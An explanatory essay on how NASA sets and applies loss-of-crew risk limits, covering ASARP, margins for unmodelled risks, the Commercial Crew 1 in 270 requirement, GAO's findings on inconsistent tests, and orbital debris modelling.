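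In his December 2011 presentation, Groen credited the policy with changing how programmes worked. He said that, among other effects, programmes were considering the total risk to the crew instead of only one hazard at a time, and looking at safety when they made their first design choices. One would expect a target to have these benefits even if no vehicle were ever cancelled.

NASA left thresholds for other destinations to later decisions. Everett and colleagues argue that this is the right approach, because setting a minimum level of safety means judging that a particular mission is worth the danger, which requires knowing what the mission is for. They add that the minimum could be comparative instead of numeric, such as "at least as safe as previous missions of the same type". Analysts would then not have to estimate the absolute risk of either the new mission or the earlier ones, but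 the standard would be low if the earlier missions were dangerous; a vehicle slightly safer than the early Shuttle, for example, would pass.

### As safe as reasonably practicable

A programme has to make its vehicle as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP) outside the middle zone too, although the three zones can give the impression that this applies only there. British safety practice may encourage that reading. Diagrams of the British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), usually show a band of tolerable risk above a "broadly acceptable" region. Regulators seldom ask for further precautions in the broadly acceptable region, even though the legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones continues there.

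NASA's principle applies at every level of risk. NASA (2011) introduced it in the first volume of the *System Safety Handbook*, six months after the memo, as a requirement separate from the minimum level of safety. Dezfuli and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that it is hard to justify accepting any level of safety if someone could easily improve it. Because the two requirements are separate, a vehicle can meet both, neither, or either one alone.

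| | As safe as reasonably practicable | Could reasonably be safer |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the minimum** | Adequately safe | Tolerable, but the programme should make the improvements |
| **Misses the minimum** | Inherently unsafe, because reaching the minimum would mean intolerable sacrifices elsewhere | Unsafe as designed, and improvements may or may not be enough |

The common reading leaves out the top right-hand state. Even a capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 5,000 would be in that state if a cheap change could make it safer. The bottom left-hand state shows why NASA also needs a threshold, since engineers may have done everything reasonable and still have a vehicle that is too dangerous to fly.

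ASARP also limits the discretion that the 2010 handbook gave to decision-makers. Dezfuli and colleagues write that a decision-maker should give safety more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance, but they don't say how much more. They accept that the boundaries of "reasonably practicable" are blurred and depend on engineering and management judgement.

The status of good engineering practice is less settled. In 2022, Everett and colleagues suggested that following applicable good practice might be a minimum condition for ASARP, although a company could propose another way to achieve the same purpose. By 2026, Everett was asking only that designers consider good practice and the best available technology. He cites complaints from the nuclear industry that the equivalent British requirement has become "far too prescriptive" and stifles innovation. The looser requirement gives companies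 with unusual designs more freedom, but it is harder to check, because a reviewer can more easily see whether a design follows a standard than whether its designers considered the standard properly.

### The objection from decision analysis

Standard decision analysis has no place for ASARP. It gives every outcome a value in money, multiplies each value by its probability, and recommends the option with the highest total, known as the expected value. For a mission on which any failure also kills the crew, Everett writes the expected value as:

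E[V] = P × R − C − (1 − P) × L

P is the probability of success, R is the value of what the mission achieves, C is the cost of the system and L is the value of the lives at risk. L already includes the danger to the crew. On this view, any further priority for safety counts the same lives twice and leads NASA to pay more for safety than it would elsewhere. Everett points out that the method doesn't need a limit on tolerable risk either, so the objection applies to the threshold as well as to ASARP.

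The analysis requires a value for L. Everett cites the US health department's figures for 2026, which run from $6.2 million to $20.3 million per life, with a central estimate of $13.4 million. The best design can change with the figure chosen. Putting any definite price on astronauts' lives also conflicts with the idea behind ASARP that life is "precious beyond measure" and that NASA should not trade it away unless the mission demands it.

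Everett's reply is to work backwards. Instead of choosing a value for the crew's lives, he asks how high that value could be before flying the mission stopped being worthwhile. Setting the expected value to zero gives the answer for each design:

L = (P × R − C) / (1 − P)

The design with the highest result is ASARP. For example, suppose a mission with a crew of four is worth $2 billion if it succeeds, and NASA can choose among three designs.

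| Design | Risk of losing crew and mission | Cost | Expected value at $13.4 million per life | Highest value of the crew at which flying is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 100 | $1.00 billion | $979 million | $98 billion |
| Shielded | 1 in 250 | $1.05 billion | $942 million | $236 billion |
| Heavily shielded | 1 in 300 | $1.40 billion | $593 million | $178 billion |

Ordinary decision analysis selects the basic capsule unless each astronaut's life is valued at more than about $1.6 billion. Everett's method selects the shielded one. It rules out the heavily shielded capsule because that design outperforms the others only if the crew is valued at more than $523 billion, and at that value no version of the mission is worth flying. The method therefore finds the safest design that anyone could justify by expected value, whatever they think a life is worth.

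This defines "reasonably practicable" precisely without putting a price on an astronaut's life, and it gives managers a principled basis for deciding when to stop adding safety measures. Everett hopes it will help them resist "ASARP creep", the gradual addition of measures that cost too much for what they achieve. But the answer depends on the value of the mission. In this example, the shielded capsule is the right choice if success is worth between about $1.1 billion and $3.15 billion. Below that range the right choice is the basic capsule, and above it the heavily shielded one. Everett accepts that the value of discovery is hard to estimate and suggests checking how the choice changes across a range of values. That would work well here because the shielded capsule is the right choice across a wide range.

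A committed decision analyst would probably not be persuaded. The shielded capsule costs $50 million more than the basic one and recovers $12 million of that by making the mission more likely to succeed. The other $38 million prevents an average of 0.024 deaths. At the health department's central figure, the same money should save nearly three lives elsewhere. Everett has shown how to apply a special priority for astronauts' lives consistently, but the case for that priority is still ethical. His method also doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so NASA would still need a threshold.

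### Allowing for risks outside the model

Groen's presentation raised the question of which stage of a vehicle's life the calculated risk should describe. It could be the risk of the first flight, of a flight after the vehicle has been proven, or of a mature design in which only uncontrollable hazards remain. Past programmes had assumed a mature system, but that assumption poorly suits a threshold for new vehicles, whose early flights are more dangerous because nobody has yet found all the flaws.

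The threshold is supposed to apply to a vehicle's actual risk, including the risk from unknown and underappreciated (UU) scenarios. Dezfuli and colleagues distinguish UU scenarios from risks that analysts have underestimated only because they have not yet studied them in detail.

To allow for these scenarios, NASA's safety office proposed a safety performance margin, which reserves part of the tolerable risk for what the model leaves out. The calculated risk would have to fit within the rest. Engineers similarly reserve spare mass early in a design because spacecraft tend to get heavier.

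Dezfuli and colleagues report that on early Shuttle flights the risk from UU scenarios was at least three times the risk from known ones, a finding they take from the reconstruction of the Shuttle's past risk. If the unmodelled risk is three times the modelled risk, the total is four times the modelled risk. A vehicle that just meets the station threshold may then have a calculated risk of only:

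(1/150) ÷ 4 = 1/600

The margin is the other three-quarters of the allowance, or 1 in 200. The invented capsule's calculated risk of 1 in 299 is about half the threshold, but its total risk would be about 1 in 75, which is twice the threshold. A vehicle with a calculated risk of exactly 1 in 270 would have a total risk of 1 in 67.5, which is coincidentally the rate at which NASA lost Shuttle crews.

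The right size for the margin is hard to know. Benjamin and colleagues studied several rocket families, comparing the total risk early in each programme with the part that came from known hazards. The table adds the Shuttle and shows what each ratio would mean for the station threshold.

| Record | Total risk divided by known risk | Calculated risk allowed under a threshold of 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|
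| Delta | about 1 | 1 in 150 |
| Atlas | about 3 | 1 in 450 |
| Shuttle, early flights | at least 4 | 1 in 600 |
| Shuttle, just before Challenger's last flight | about 5 | 1 in 750 |
| Soyuz and Molniya | about 10 | 1 in 1,500 |

The differences have plausible explanations. Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz and Molniya rockets under extreme time pressure. Delta's designers started from Thor, an earlier rocket that had failed on five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor's failures had exposed most of the hidden flaws. But an analyst choosing a ratio for a new capsule could defend almost any figure in the table, depending on which rocket the capsule seems to resemble.

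Nuclear power gives a similar range. The first full risk assessment of commercial reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two came within about 4,000 years of operation, ten times the predicted rate. Three accidents are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of having at least that many would have been only about 4%. Inadequate control-room instruments contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators' mistakes contributed to the one at Chernobyl. The assessment had left out both failures.

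NASA (2014) accordingly treats the margin as a best estimate. Estimates of UU risk are so uncertain that a high-confidence margin would be difficult to justify. Cost and schedule reserves, by comparison, are supposed to give a 70% chance of staying within the limit.

The margin also gives a programme that misses its requirement an alternative to making the vehicle safer. It can argue for a smaller margin, for example by simplifying the design or strengthening oversight. These changes may well reduce hidden risk, since the causes of UU scenarios include complexity, poor communication, weak review and pressure to meet tight budgets, but nobody can measure the improvement. If managers persuaded NASA to lower the ratio from four to three, the allowed calculated risk would rise from 1 in 600 to 1 in 450, and a capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 500 would pass without any change to its hardware.

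A fixed margin can also penalise analysts for finding a hazard. Suppose a capsule's calculated risk is 1 in 600 and its analysts discover a scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk rises to 1 in 375, which breaks the requirement, although the capsule is no more dangerous than before. If the scenario was one the margin was meant to cover, NASA could reasonably shrink the margin by the same amount. In the approach Dezfuli and colleagues describe, the programme normally has to bring the calculated risk back down instead. That is better for the crew, but it gives a programme close to its limit a reason not to search too thoroughly for hazards.

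### Whether NASA used the margin

NASA does not appear to have applied such a margin to the station threshold. The 2011 policy has no instructions for accounting for UU scenarios. Groen described allowances and discount factors as still under debate in December 2011, and Dezfuli and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the safety office was still investigating how to set them. The second volume of the *System Safety Handbook*, which NASA had expected to finish in 2012, provided a method when it came out in November 2014. NASA had already signed its Commercial Crew contracts by then, and it presented the volume as a vision for perhaps ten years later.

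The requirement of 1 in 270 in those contracts is stricter than the threshold, so in practice it leaves some allowance for unmodelled risk. That allowance covers unmodelled risk only up to 0.8 times the modelled risk, about a quarter of the Shuttle's early ratio. NASA also planned to compare the calculated risk with the threshold directly. At the Shuttle's early ratio, a vehicle with an actual risk of around 1 in 38 could pass that test.

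A margin would also have been hard to explain in public. If NASA had announced that a capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 270 might have an actual risk of 1 in 67.5, it would have admitted that its new vehicles might be no safer than the Shuttle. Groen called the high initial risk of new designs a communication issue as well as a technical one.

### How far a vehicle should improve

As a rule of thumb, NASA (2014) sets the long-term goal at about half the vehicle's initial risk from known hazards. If the threshold is 1 in 150 and the initial calculated risk is 1 in 600, the goal would be about 1 in 1,200. The goal covers all sources of risk, so the vehicle's actual risk would have to fall from 1 in 150 by a factor of eight. The rule is later than the memo, so the memo's own goal may not match it.

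The human-rating rules did not specify how quickly this should happen. Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, both for the Shuttle and for the three families of rockets. At that rate, an eightfold reduction takes about 120 flights, which agrees with NASA's estimate that a system matures after 100 to 150 flights. Over the six missions that NASA first ordered from each Commercial Crew contractor, risk would fall by only about 10%. Cargo flights of a similar vehicle may help, but most crewed programmes could easily end before their vehicles reach the long-term goal.

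The curve is also smoother than the Shuttle's history, in which risk changed in steps. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the halving rate to the policy of removing each hidden hazard once it becomes apparent. This kind of improvement requires something to go wrong first, preferably on a test stand or as a close call.

### The risk-informed safety case

Meeting the threshold, allowing for hidden risks and being as safe as reasonably practicable are separate claims that rest on different kinds of evidence. NASA's *System Safety Handbook* combines them in a risk-informed safety case, an evidence-based argument like the later assurance case. The evidence can include documents that engineers already produce, such as hazard analyses, test results and the risk assessment itself.

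Dezfuli and colleagues divide the argument that a vehicle meets the threshold between two organisations. Suppose a company is building the invented capsule and NASA has set a requirement of 1 in 600. The company uses the risk assessment and tests of the valves, parachutes and shielding to argue that the capsule's calculated risk is no higher than 1 in 600. The NASA programme managing the company uses the history of similar vehicles and its knowledge of how the company works to argue that 1 in 600 leaves enough room for UU scenarios. If both arguments are sound, the capsule meets the threshold of 1 in 150. The company doesn't have to quantify hazards that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't set the allowance for them.

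NASA (2014) requires a company to look for every credible way the system could fail and show what it has done about each, as well as make the positive case that the system is safe. This is meant to discourage companies from collecting only favourable evidence. An independent team then reviews the case for NASA to look for flaws in the argument. The company must update the case at major reviews and when circumstances change, such as when a budget cut rules out a test the argument relied on.

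As with calculated risk, the official who accepts the risk can disagree with the case and with the reviewers, so a weak case grounds a vehicle only if someone with authority decides it should.

Everett and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to cover mission success as well as safety. Their proposal, a forerunner of the 2025 framework, does not prescribe failure tolerance or design margins. A company could therefore propose flying with fewer spares than the usual rules require and argue that its design is safe for other reasons.

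## Commercial Crew and the requirement of 1 in 270

NASA officials told GAO in 2018 that Commercial Crew was the agency's first programme to use loss of crew as a safety threshold. In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing, for its Starliner capsule, and up to $2.6 billion with SpaceX, for Crew Dragon. The companies would own the capsules and make the design decisions. A limit on P(LOC) let NASA specify how safe the capsules had to be without telling the companies how to build them.

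The figure of 1 in 270 is older than the contracts. Spaceflight Now reported it in December 2010 as part of a set of standards for commercial crew vehicles. The set also included separate limits for launch and re-entry. Later sources give different combinations of limits.

| Source | Whole mission of 210 days | Ascent and entry | Left for the time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards of December 2010 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 587 |
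| Programme manager Ed Mango, 2011 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 500 each | Nothing |
| Requirements documents of 2015 and 2017 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 combined | 1 in 333 |

The last column subtracts the limits for ascent and entry from the limit for the whole mission. In Mango's version the result is negative, because the two limits of 1 in 500 add up to 1 in 250, which exceeds 1 in 270 even without any risk in orbit.

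Mango's limits still make sense as ceilings, though a capsule cannot reach all of them at once. A capsule with an ascent risk of exactly 1 in 500 could comply only if the combined risk of its time in orbit and entry stayed below 1 in 587. Mango told *Air & Space* magazine, in an interview quoted by Boing Boing, that he did not want a company to decide that a very safe ascent excused weaker protection on the way down.

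Mango may have misspoken and applied the combined limit to each phase. The combined limit in the later documents is 1 in 500, the sum of two limits of 1 in 1,000.

The combined limit gives up some of the protection he described. Under NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015), analysts calculate the ascent and entry risks separately but compare only their sum with the limit. A capsule with an ascent risk of 1 in 10,000 and an entry risk of 1 in 526 would pass. Under the 2010 standards, its entry risk would have been nearly twice the entry limit.

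### What the calculation counts

The requirement in the 2015 document covers the time from when the crew boards on the launch pad until they leave the capsule after landing. It includes only accidents that begin with the company's own system. A fire that started in the station and killed a visiting astronaut would presumably not count, so the total risk of a six-month stay is higher than the capsule's figure.

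Some of the rules for the calculation overstate the risk of a typical mission. They assume a mission of 210 days, the longest a capsule must be able to stay docked, although crews normally change over after about 180. Suppose a capsule just meets the limit of 1 in 270, with a combined risk of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. If the remaining risk accumulates evenly in orbit, the total for a 180-day mission is about 1 in 289.

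NASA treats rescue more generously. If a fault leaves a docked capsule unable to return, its crew can wait on the station for another vehicle. NASA had not finished planning such rescues, so it told analysts to assume a success rate between 97% and 99%, multiplied by the chance that the rescue capsule re-enters safely. A fault that stranded the crew on 1 mission in 100 would then add only about 1 in 5,000 to the risk of losing them.

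A capsule could therefore have a serious defect and still have a low estimated risk of losing the crew. NASA's separate limit on loss of mission, 1 in 55, partly addresses this because it covers stranded crews as well as aborted launches, failed dockings and early returns. The fault in this example would account for more than half of the risk that limit allows.

Rescue helps only if somebody knows the capsule is damaged, but the 2015 rules give no credit for inspections by the station's cameras. NASA explained that it wanted to measure the design's robustness, which the company could manage alone.

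### The looser limit of 2015

NASA relaxed the overall limit in its requirements document from 1 in 270 to 1 in 200 in March 2015, six months after signing the contracts. This raised the permitted risk by 35%. If the allowance for ascent and entry was already 1 in 500, all of the increase went to the time in orbit, where the permitted risk rose by 76%.

According to the document's change record, the new value was meant to measure how well a design withstands micrometeoroids and orbital debris. NASA had updated its debris model in 2014, and the newer model made any given limit harder to meet. A capsule that only just met 1 in 270 under the old model would only just meet 1 in 200 under the new one if the new model raised its orbital risk by 76%. NASA may therefore have been trying to require the same hardware as before.

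Whether that counts as lowering the standard depends on its purpose. If it was a specification for the companies, holding the hardware constant was fair to them. But if it was the limit on how much danger NASA would tolerate, the agency raised that limit after learning that the danger was greater.

The contracts kept the older figure of 1 in 270. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017), signed by the programme manager, Kathy Lueders, still set a limit of 1 in 200. Yet in 2018 NASA told GAO that a certification requirements document held both companies to 1 in 270. The most likely explanation is that the contracts tied the companies to an earlier edition.

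### Four offices and four tests

Loss of crew had been one of the programme's top risks since 2015, because managers feared that neither company could meet the requirement of 1 in 270. A member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called it the programme's number one safety concern in 2017.

By November 2017 the deputy programme manager, Lisa Colloredo, was more hopeful. She told a NASA advisory committee that both companies would probably meet the requirement or come close, as Foust (2017) reported in *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. If either fell slightly short, NASA could decide whether to accept the difference.

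Whether a company met the requirement also depended on which NASA office did the calculation. In July 2018, GAO found that four offices each planned to use a different combination of loss-of-crew limit, debris model and credit for inspections.

| Office | Limit | Debris model | Credit for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification, assessed by the chief of safety and mission assurance | 1 in 150 | Updated | Yes |
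| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Former | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | Updated for SpaceX, former for Boeing | No |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | No |

The invented capsule illustrates what this could mean, again assuming that a new model doubles its estimated debris risk and that inspections catch half of the dangerous damage.

| Test | Calculated risk | Limit | Result |
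|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification | 1 in 299 | 1 in 150 | Pass |
| Programme office | 1 in 299 | 1 in 270 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, if Boeing built it | 1 in 299 | 1 in 270 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, if SpaceX built it | 1 in 217 | 1 in 270 | Fail |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 217 | 1 in 200 | Pass |

The same capsule would satisfy Boeing's contract but breach SpaceX's. If SpaceX had built it, the programme office and the contracting officer would also have disagreed about whether it met the 1 in 270 requirement.

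In the first of GAO's two examples, both companies miss the contract requirement but pass NASA's test because NASA gives credit for inspections. This could easily happen, since NASA's limit is also much looser.

In the second, Boeing meets 1 in 270 under the old debris model but fails the agency's test of 1 in 150 under the new one. That is possible, but for the hypothetical capsule to fail the agency's test, the new model would have to raise its debris risk more than sevenfold, even with inspections catching half of the damage.

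### One stated tolerance or a design tool

GAO based its case for a single tolerance on federal internal control standards, under which managers should define the risk they will accept in specific and measurable terms. A limit without agreed rules for calculating the risk does not meet those standards. Officials deciding whether to certify a capsule could receive several answers, each correct under its own rules, and their understanding of the risk would depend on whose presentation they heard. GAO recommended that the chief of safety, the head of human exploration, the programme manager and the contracting officer agree on an approach before the certification review.

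NASA accepted this only in part. It replied that the 2011 memo had already documented the agency's risk tolerance and that the companies had to meet 1 in 270, but it admitted that having several documents could be confusing. GAO answered that NASA still had not decided which debris model to use or whether to count inspections.

There is a reasonable case for having more than one limit. The agency's test estimates how dangerous a mission would be after NASA has done what it can to protect the crew, so it should include inspections, while the contract test measures what the company has built.

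Even the old debris model may have a place in a contract, because keeping the model a company agreed to avoids another dispute over price. Boeing and SpaceX signed fixed-price contracts, and a company can ask for more money if NASA later changes the requirements. By April 2018, such changes had added about $191 million to Boeing's development contract and $91 million to SpaceX's.

But an outdated debris model is a poor guide to whether astronauts should fly, because the debris in orbit does not depend on the contract's assumptions. The programme office's plan to use the old model for both companies, even though SpaceX's contract specified the new one, is much harder to defend than having several limits.

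The programme manager told GAO that the loss-of-crew metric is best used as a design tool. If so, the inconsistencies matter less, because a better debris shield lowers the calculated risk under either model. Colloredo similarly told the advisory committee that the requirement had "served its purpose" by drawing attention to the main sources of risk, and she credited it with more robust thermal protection and additional parachute testing.

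This is good evidence that the requirement improved the capsules, but it does not show that a target alone would have been enough. Under a fixed-price contract, a company normally pays for extra shielding itself. However, Boeing and SpaceX had to satisfy NASA's requirements before they could fly regular missions, so they had a financial reason to reduce the estimated risk. They might have done less if they could have flown those missions without meeting the target.

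Using the loss-of-crew requirement as a design tool also directs effort towards the dangers included in the model. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* lists helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute anomalies among the problems that Starliner's flight tests uncovered. More debris shielding would not have prevented any of these. The shielding may still have been justified, but managers who judged the programme's progress mainly by the loss-of-crew number could have thought it safer than it was.

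NASA agreed to document the lessons it had learned from using loss of crew as a threshold, and in 2018 it expected to finish by May 2019. According to GAO's later record of the recommendations, officials said in August 2025 that they were waiting for Starliner's certification review. NASA OIG now expects Starliner to be certified in 2027 at the earliest, so the lessons may come too late to help the Artemis programme choose its own limits.

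### How both companies came to comply

In September 2018, two months after GAO's report, both companies said on a conference panel that they could meet the requirement (Foust, 2018, *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*). Boeing's John Mulholland said his company's analysis showed that it did better than NASA's limits for the whole mission, for ascent and entry, and for loss of mission. SpaceX's Benjamin Reed said his company was in a similar position.

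Lueders did not confirm either claim, because NASA was still examining the companies' models. She also said she did not believe loss of crew was "the safety number".

NASA eventually agreed with the companies. GAO's record shows that the programme documented Boeing's compliance in August 2019 and SpaceX's in March 2020. Several things could have moved the estimates between 2017 and then:

- **Hardware.** The extra debris shielding and stronger thermal protection made the capsules safer as well as improving the numbers.
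- **Tests.** By April 2018 NASA had funded about $27 million of extra parachute testing for Boeing and $34 million for SpaceX. Good results can lower a mean estimate without any change to the parachutes, because they make the worst possibilities less likely.
- **Models.** NASA was using experiments on the station and on cargo Dragons to improve its estimates of the danger from debris, and it was reviewing each company's analysis.
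- **Contract assumptions.** If the rules that GAO described in 2018 still applied, NASA judged Boeing with the old debris model and SpaceX with the new one.

Credit for inspections should not have contributed to the improvement, because the contract test excluded it. GAO's record does not break down the improvement by the other causes, so it is unclear how much came from safer capsules and how much from revised calculations.

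It is also unclear whether NASA ever reconciled its four tests. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented after the programme determined its risk tolerance and recorded that each company had met the requirement in its own contract, but this does not establish that the two capsules passed the same test.

### Whether NASA issued a waiver

NASA had told GAO that if a capsule did not meet the requirement of 1 in 270, the programme would request a waiver during human-rating certification. GAO's record mentions no waiver for either company, and neither would have needed one after NASA found that its capsule had met the requirement.

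NASA's *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* lets Boeing ask a government board for a variance, meaning formal relief from a requirement. An exception gives permanent relief, a deviation gives temporary relief during design, and a waiver gives temporary relief after NASA has approved the baseline system.

If the board refused the variance, Boeing would have to bring the capsule into compliance or reduce the risk enough for NASA to accept the variance. The contract also required Boeing to reduce safety risks to the "lowest achievable level" throughout the capsule's life, so Boeing was supposed to keep looking for improvements even after meeting the 1 in 270 requirement.

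### How little the compliance findings rested on flight

When NASA recorded Boeing's compliance, Starliner had never been to space. It made its first, uncrewed flight four months later, in December 2019. A wrongly set clock made the capsule waste propellant, so it could not reach the station.

Crew Dragon had made one uncrewed trip to the station when the same capsule exploded on the ground in April 2019, during a test of its escape engines. The explosion came about a month after that trip and seven months after Reed's statement. SpaceX's investigation found that propellant had leaked into a high-pressure helium line and then struck a titanium valve, which ignited. The engineers had not expected titanium to react like that. SpaceX replaced the valves with disks that seal the line until it is needed.

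The explosion is a clear example of an unknown or underappreciated scenario. Nobody knew that the reaction was a danger, so the analysis that Reed described in 2018 almost certainly didn't give it the right weight. SpaceX fixed the fault before anyone flew, which is a good argument for testing. The explosion also suggests that a company could have calculated a risk below 1 in 270 in good faith for a capsule that was considerably more dangerous.

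### The estimates before the first crewed flights

NASA estimated Crew Dragon's risk of losing its crew at 1 in 276 before the spacecraft first carried astronauts in May 2020. The estimate for Starliner before its crewed test flight in June 2024 was 1 in 295.

Both figures are only slightly better than the requirement. Crew Dragon's estimated risk is about 2% below the limit, or one fewer lost crew in roughly 12,400 missions, and Starliner's is about 8% below.

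The uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than these margins. If each estimate is a mean with the same lognormal uncertainty as the 2009 Shuttle assessment, there is a 42% chance that Crew Dragon's true risk was above 1 in 270 and a 31% chance that Starliner's was. The uncertainty is probably greater for new capsules than for a vehicle that had been flying for 28 years, and these figures also exclude any risks the models missed.

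Both estimates ended up just inside the limit, and bias may be the reason, since analysts who know the answer they need can unintentionally settle doubtful assumptions in its favour. But an honest design process would often give the same result, because engineers working to a fixed price and a tight weight limit have good reasons to stop adding shielding once the capsule meets the requirement. It is impossible to tell from the two estimates alone which happened.

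Starliner's estimated risk was about 6% lower than Crew Dragon's, but this does not show that it was the safer capsule. If each estimate followed the rules in its own contract, Boeing's used the older and more favourable debris model. NASA later classed Starliner's crewed test flight as a mishap of the most serious type, and it still has not certified the capsule.

### What Crew Dragon's record can confirm

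NASA certified Crew Dragon in November 2020. According to NASA OIG, it has now completed 12 crewed missions, none of which has killed anyone. The formula for a run of flights without a loss, turned round, gives the highest risk that such a record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 missions the result is 22%, so the record shows with 95% confidence only that Crew Dragon loses a crew on fewer than 1 mission in 4.5. At 50% confidence the figure is 1 in 18, still 15 times the risk the contract allows.

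The same weakness appears if one asks how often capsules of different quality would have produced this record.

| True risk per mission | Chance of 12 missions without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 270, the contract requirement | 96% |
| 1 in 150, the agency threshold | 92% |
| 1 in 67.5, the Shuttle's rate of loss | 84% |
| 1 in 27, ten times the requirement | 64% |
| 1 in 12, the Shuttle's first flight as later reconstructed | 35% |

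If someone thought in 2020 that Crew Dragon was equally likely to have a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 270 or a risk as high as the Shuttle's record, 12 successful missions should raise their estimate of the chance of the lower risk only from 50% to 53%.

Private customers have also flown in Crew Dragon, and counting their missions would help a little. Even 24 flights without a loss would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 1 in 8.5. NASA requires each company to be able to fly two missions a year. At that rate, Crew Dragon would need about 400 more years to reach the 808 flights needed to confirm 1 in 270, and NASA plans to stop using the station after 2030.

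The flights were not identical trials either. SpaceX planned to use new capsules for its early NASA missions and reuse them later, with NASA's approval. A reused capsule may have worn parts that a new one doesn't, but engineers have had a chance to inspect it after a flight.

Those inspections are probably more useful than the count of successes. Engineers can compare the wear on each returned heat shield and set of parachutes with their models' predictions. If the predictions are badly wrong, engineers can find out long before a fatal accident.

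## Orbital debris and the limits of what designers control

A Commercial Crew capsule depends on its rocket and parachutes for only a few minutes each, but it can spend 210 days docked to the station, where debris may hit it at any time. This long exposure is probably the main reason orbital debris affected the programme's loss-of-crew estimates more than any other hazard.

Most of the particles are tiny but very fast. An aluminium sphere 1 mm across weighs about 1.5 milligrams. At 7 km/s, it carries as much energy as a 1 kg weight dropped from nearly 4 metres and delivers it to a single point.

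Ground stations can track objects wider than about 10 cm, and the space station had maneuvered to avoid such objects 38 times by February 2024. Shields stop the smallest particles. The danger comes mainly from debris between these sizes, which is too small to track but large enough to penetrate the shield it hits.

### From particles to a probability

*MMOD Risk to the International Space Station* (Hyde, Lear and Cline, 2025) describes how NASA calculates the risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris with a program called Bumper. The first input is the flux, the number of particles that cross each square metre in a year, broken down by size, speed, direction and material. The second is the size of the smallest particle that would make each surface fail at a given speed and angle. To find these sizes, NASA has fired particles at samples of station hardware thousands of times. Laboratory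 guns reach only about 7 km/s, so engineers use computer simulations for faster impacts. They have not yet simulated these impacts for every type of shield.

Bumper divides the spacecraft's surface into small patches. For each one it multiplies the flux of particles big enough to get through (F) by the area (A) and the time exposed (t), then adds up the results. For a single patch, the expected number of penetrations is:

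N = F × A × t

If hits arrive independently, the chance of at least one penetration is:

P = 1 − exp(−N)

Suppose the invented capsule from earlier has 10 square metres of exposed heat shield and stays docked for half a year. If 0.0005 dangerous particles cross each square metre per year, N is 0.0025, and the chance of a penetration is almost exactly 1 in 400. If half of such penetrations are fatal on entry, debris kills the crew on 0.125% of missions, which is the figure used for this capsule throughout.

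When the debris risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the time in orbit. A risk of 1 in 500 over 210 docked days falls to about 1 in 10,500 over ten days. A short test flight can therefore have a much lower loss-of-crew probability than a long mission in the same capsule.

Hyde and colleagues calculate an N of 1.54 for the whole space station from its first module in 1998 to the end of 2030, which gives a 78.6% chance of at least one critical penetration. The study counts even a tiny hole in a cabin wall as critical, so this is not the probability of a death. According to the National Academies, Bumper's designers originally treated any penetration of the station as the loss of the crew or the station, a deliberately cautious assumption. Estimating the risk of losing the crew also requires the probability that a penetration kills someone.

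The station had no known critical penetrations when the study appeared in April 2025. That is consistent with the calculation, which gives a 21% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without one. A very small hole could also have escaped notice, since equipment hides most of the station's inner walls and the crew might attribute the lost air to an existing leak.

### NASA's debris model

NASA estimates the flux of man-made particles with its Orbital Debris Engineering Model (ORDEM), which it began developing in the mid-1980s for the space station. Krisko's *The New NASA Orbital Debris Engineering Model ORDEM 3.0* describes the update that made Commercial Crew's requirement harder to meet. ORDEM 3.0 replaced a version from 2000, drew on many more hours of observations and covered orbits from low to geosynchronous, about 36,000 km high.

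The most important change for a capsule was probably that ORDEM 3.0 sorted debris by density. *ORDEM 3.0 and the Risk of High-Density Debris* (Matney, 2014) explains that earlier versions had concentrated on size alone. A steel particle is nearly three times as heavy as an aluminium one of the same size, so it can get through a shield that would stop the aluminium one. On one part of the Soyuz capsule, the shield fails against aluminium particles wider than 2.1 mm and steel particles wider than 1.3 mm. In the station study, dense particles such as steel account for about two-thirds of the total risk.

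A modest change in the model can have a large effect because small particles are so much more common than larger ones. At the station's altitude, the flux falls roughly a hundredfold between 1 mm and 2 mm. If it falls steadily over that range, particles wider than 1.3 mm outnumber those wider than 2.1 mm by about 20 to 1. Suppose an old model treats all debris as aluminium, and new data show that one particle in 20 is steel. For a shield like the one on Soyuz, the expected number of penetrations roughly doubles:

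0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

The same doubling made the hypothetical capsule fail a limit of 1 in 270 with no change to its hardware. The steep curve also magnifies errors in the impact tests. If engineers overestimate the size of particle that a shield can stop, even by 10%, the true number of penetrations is nearly twice what they calculate.

In May 2017, Donald McErlean of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that the companies' loss-of-crew numbers "depend very heavily on the model of orbital debris" (Foust, 2017, *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*). He added that the models had been "validated to some degree, but they are not perfect".

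NASA could at least have separated the effect of the updated debris model from the effect of changes to the capsules. *Bumper 3 Update for IADC Protection Manual* (Christiansen, Nagy and Hyde, 2016) lists four debris models that analysts could select in the Bumper 3 software, including ORDEM 2000 and ORDEM 3. Running each design through both would have shown how much of any change in estimated risk came from the update. This would have been more informative than having four offices choose different combinations of assumptions.

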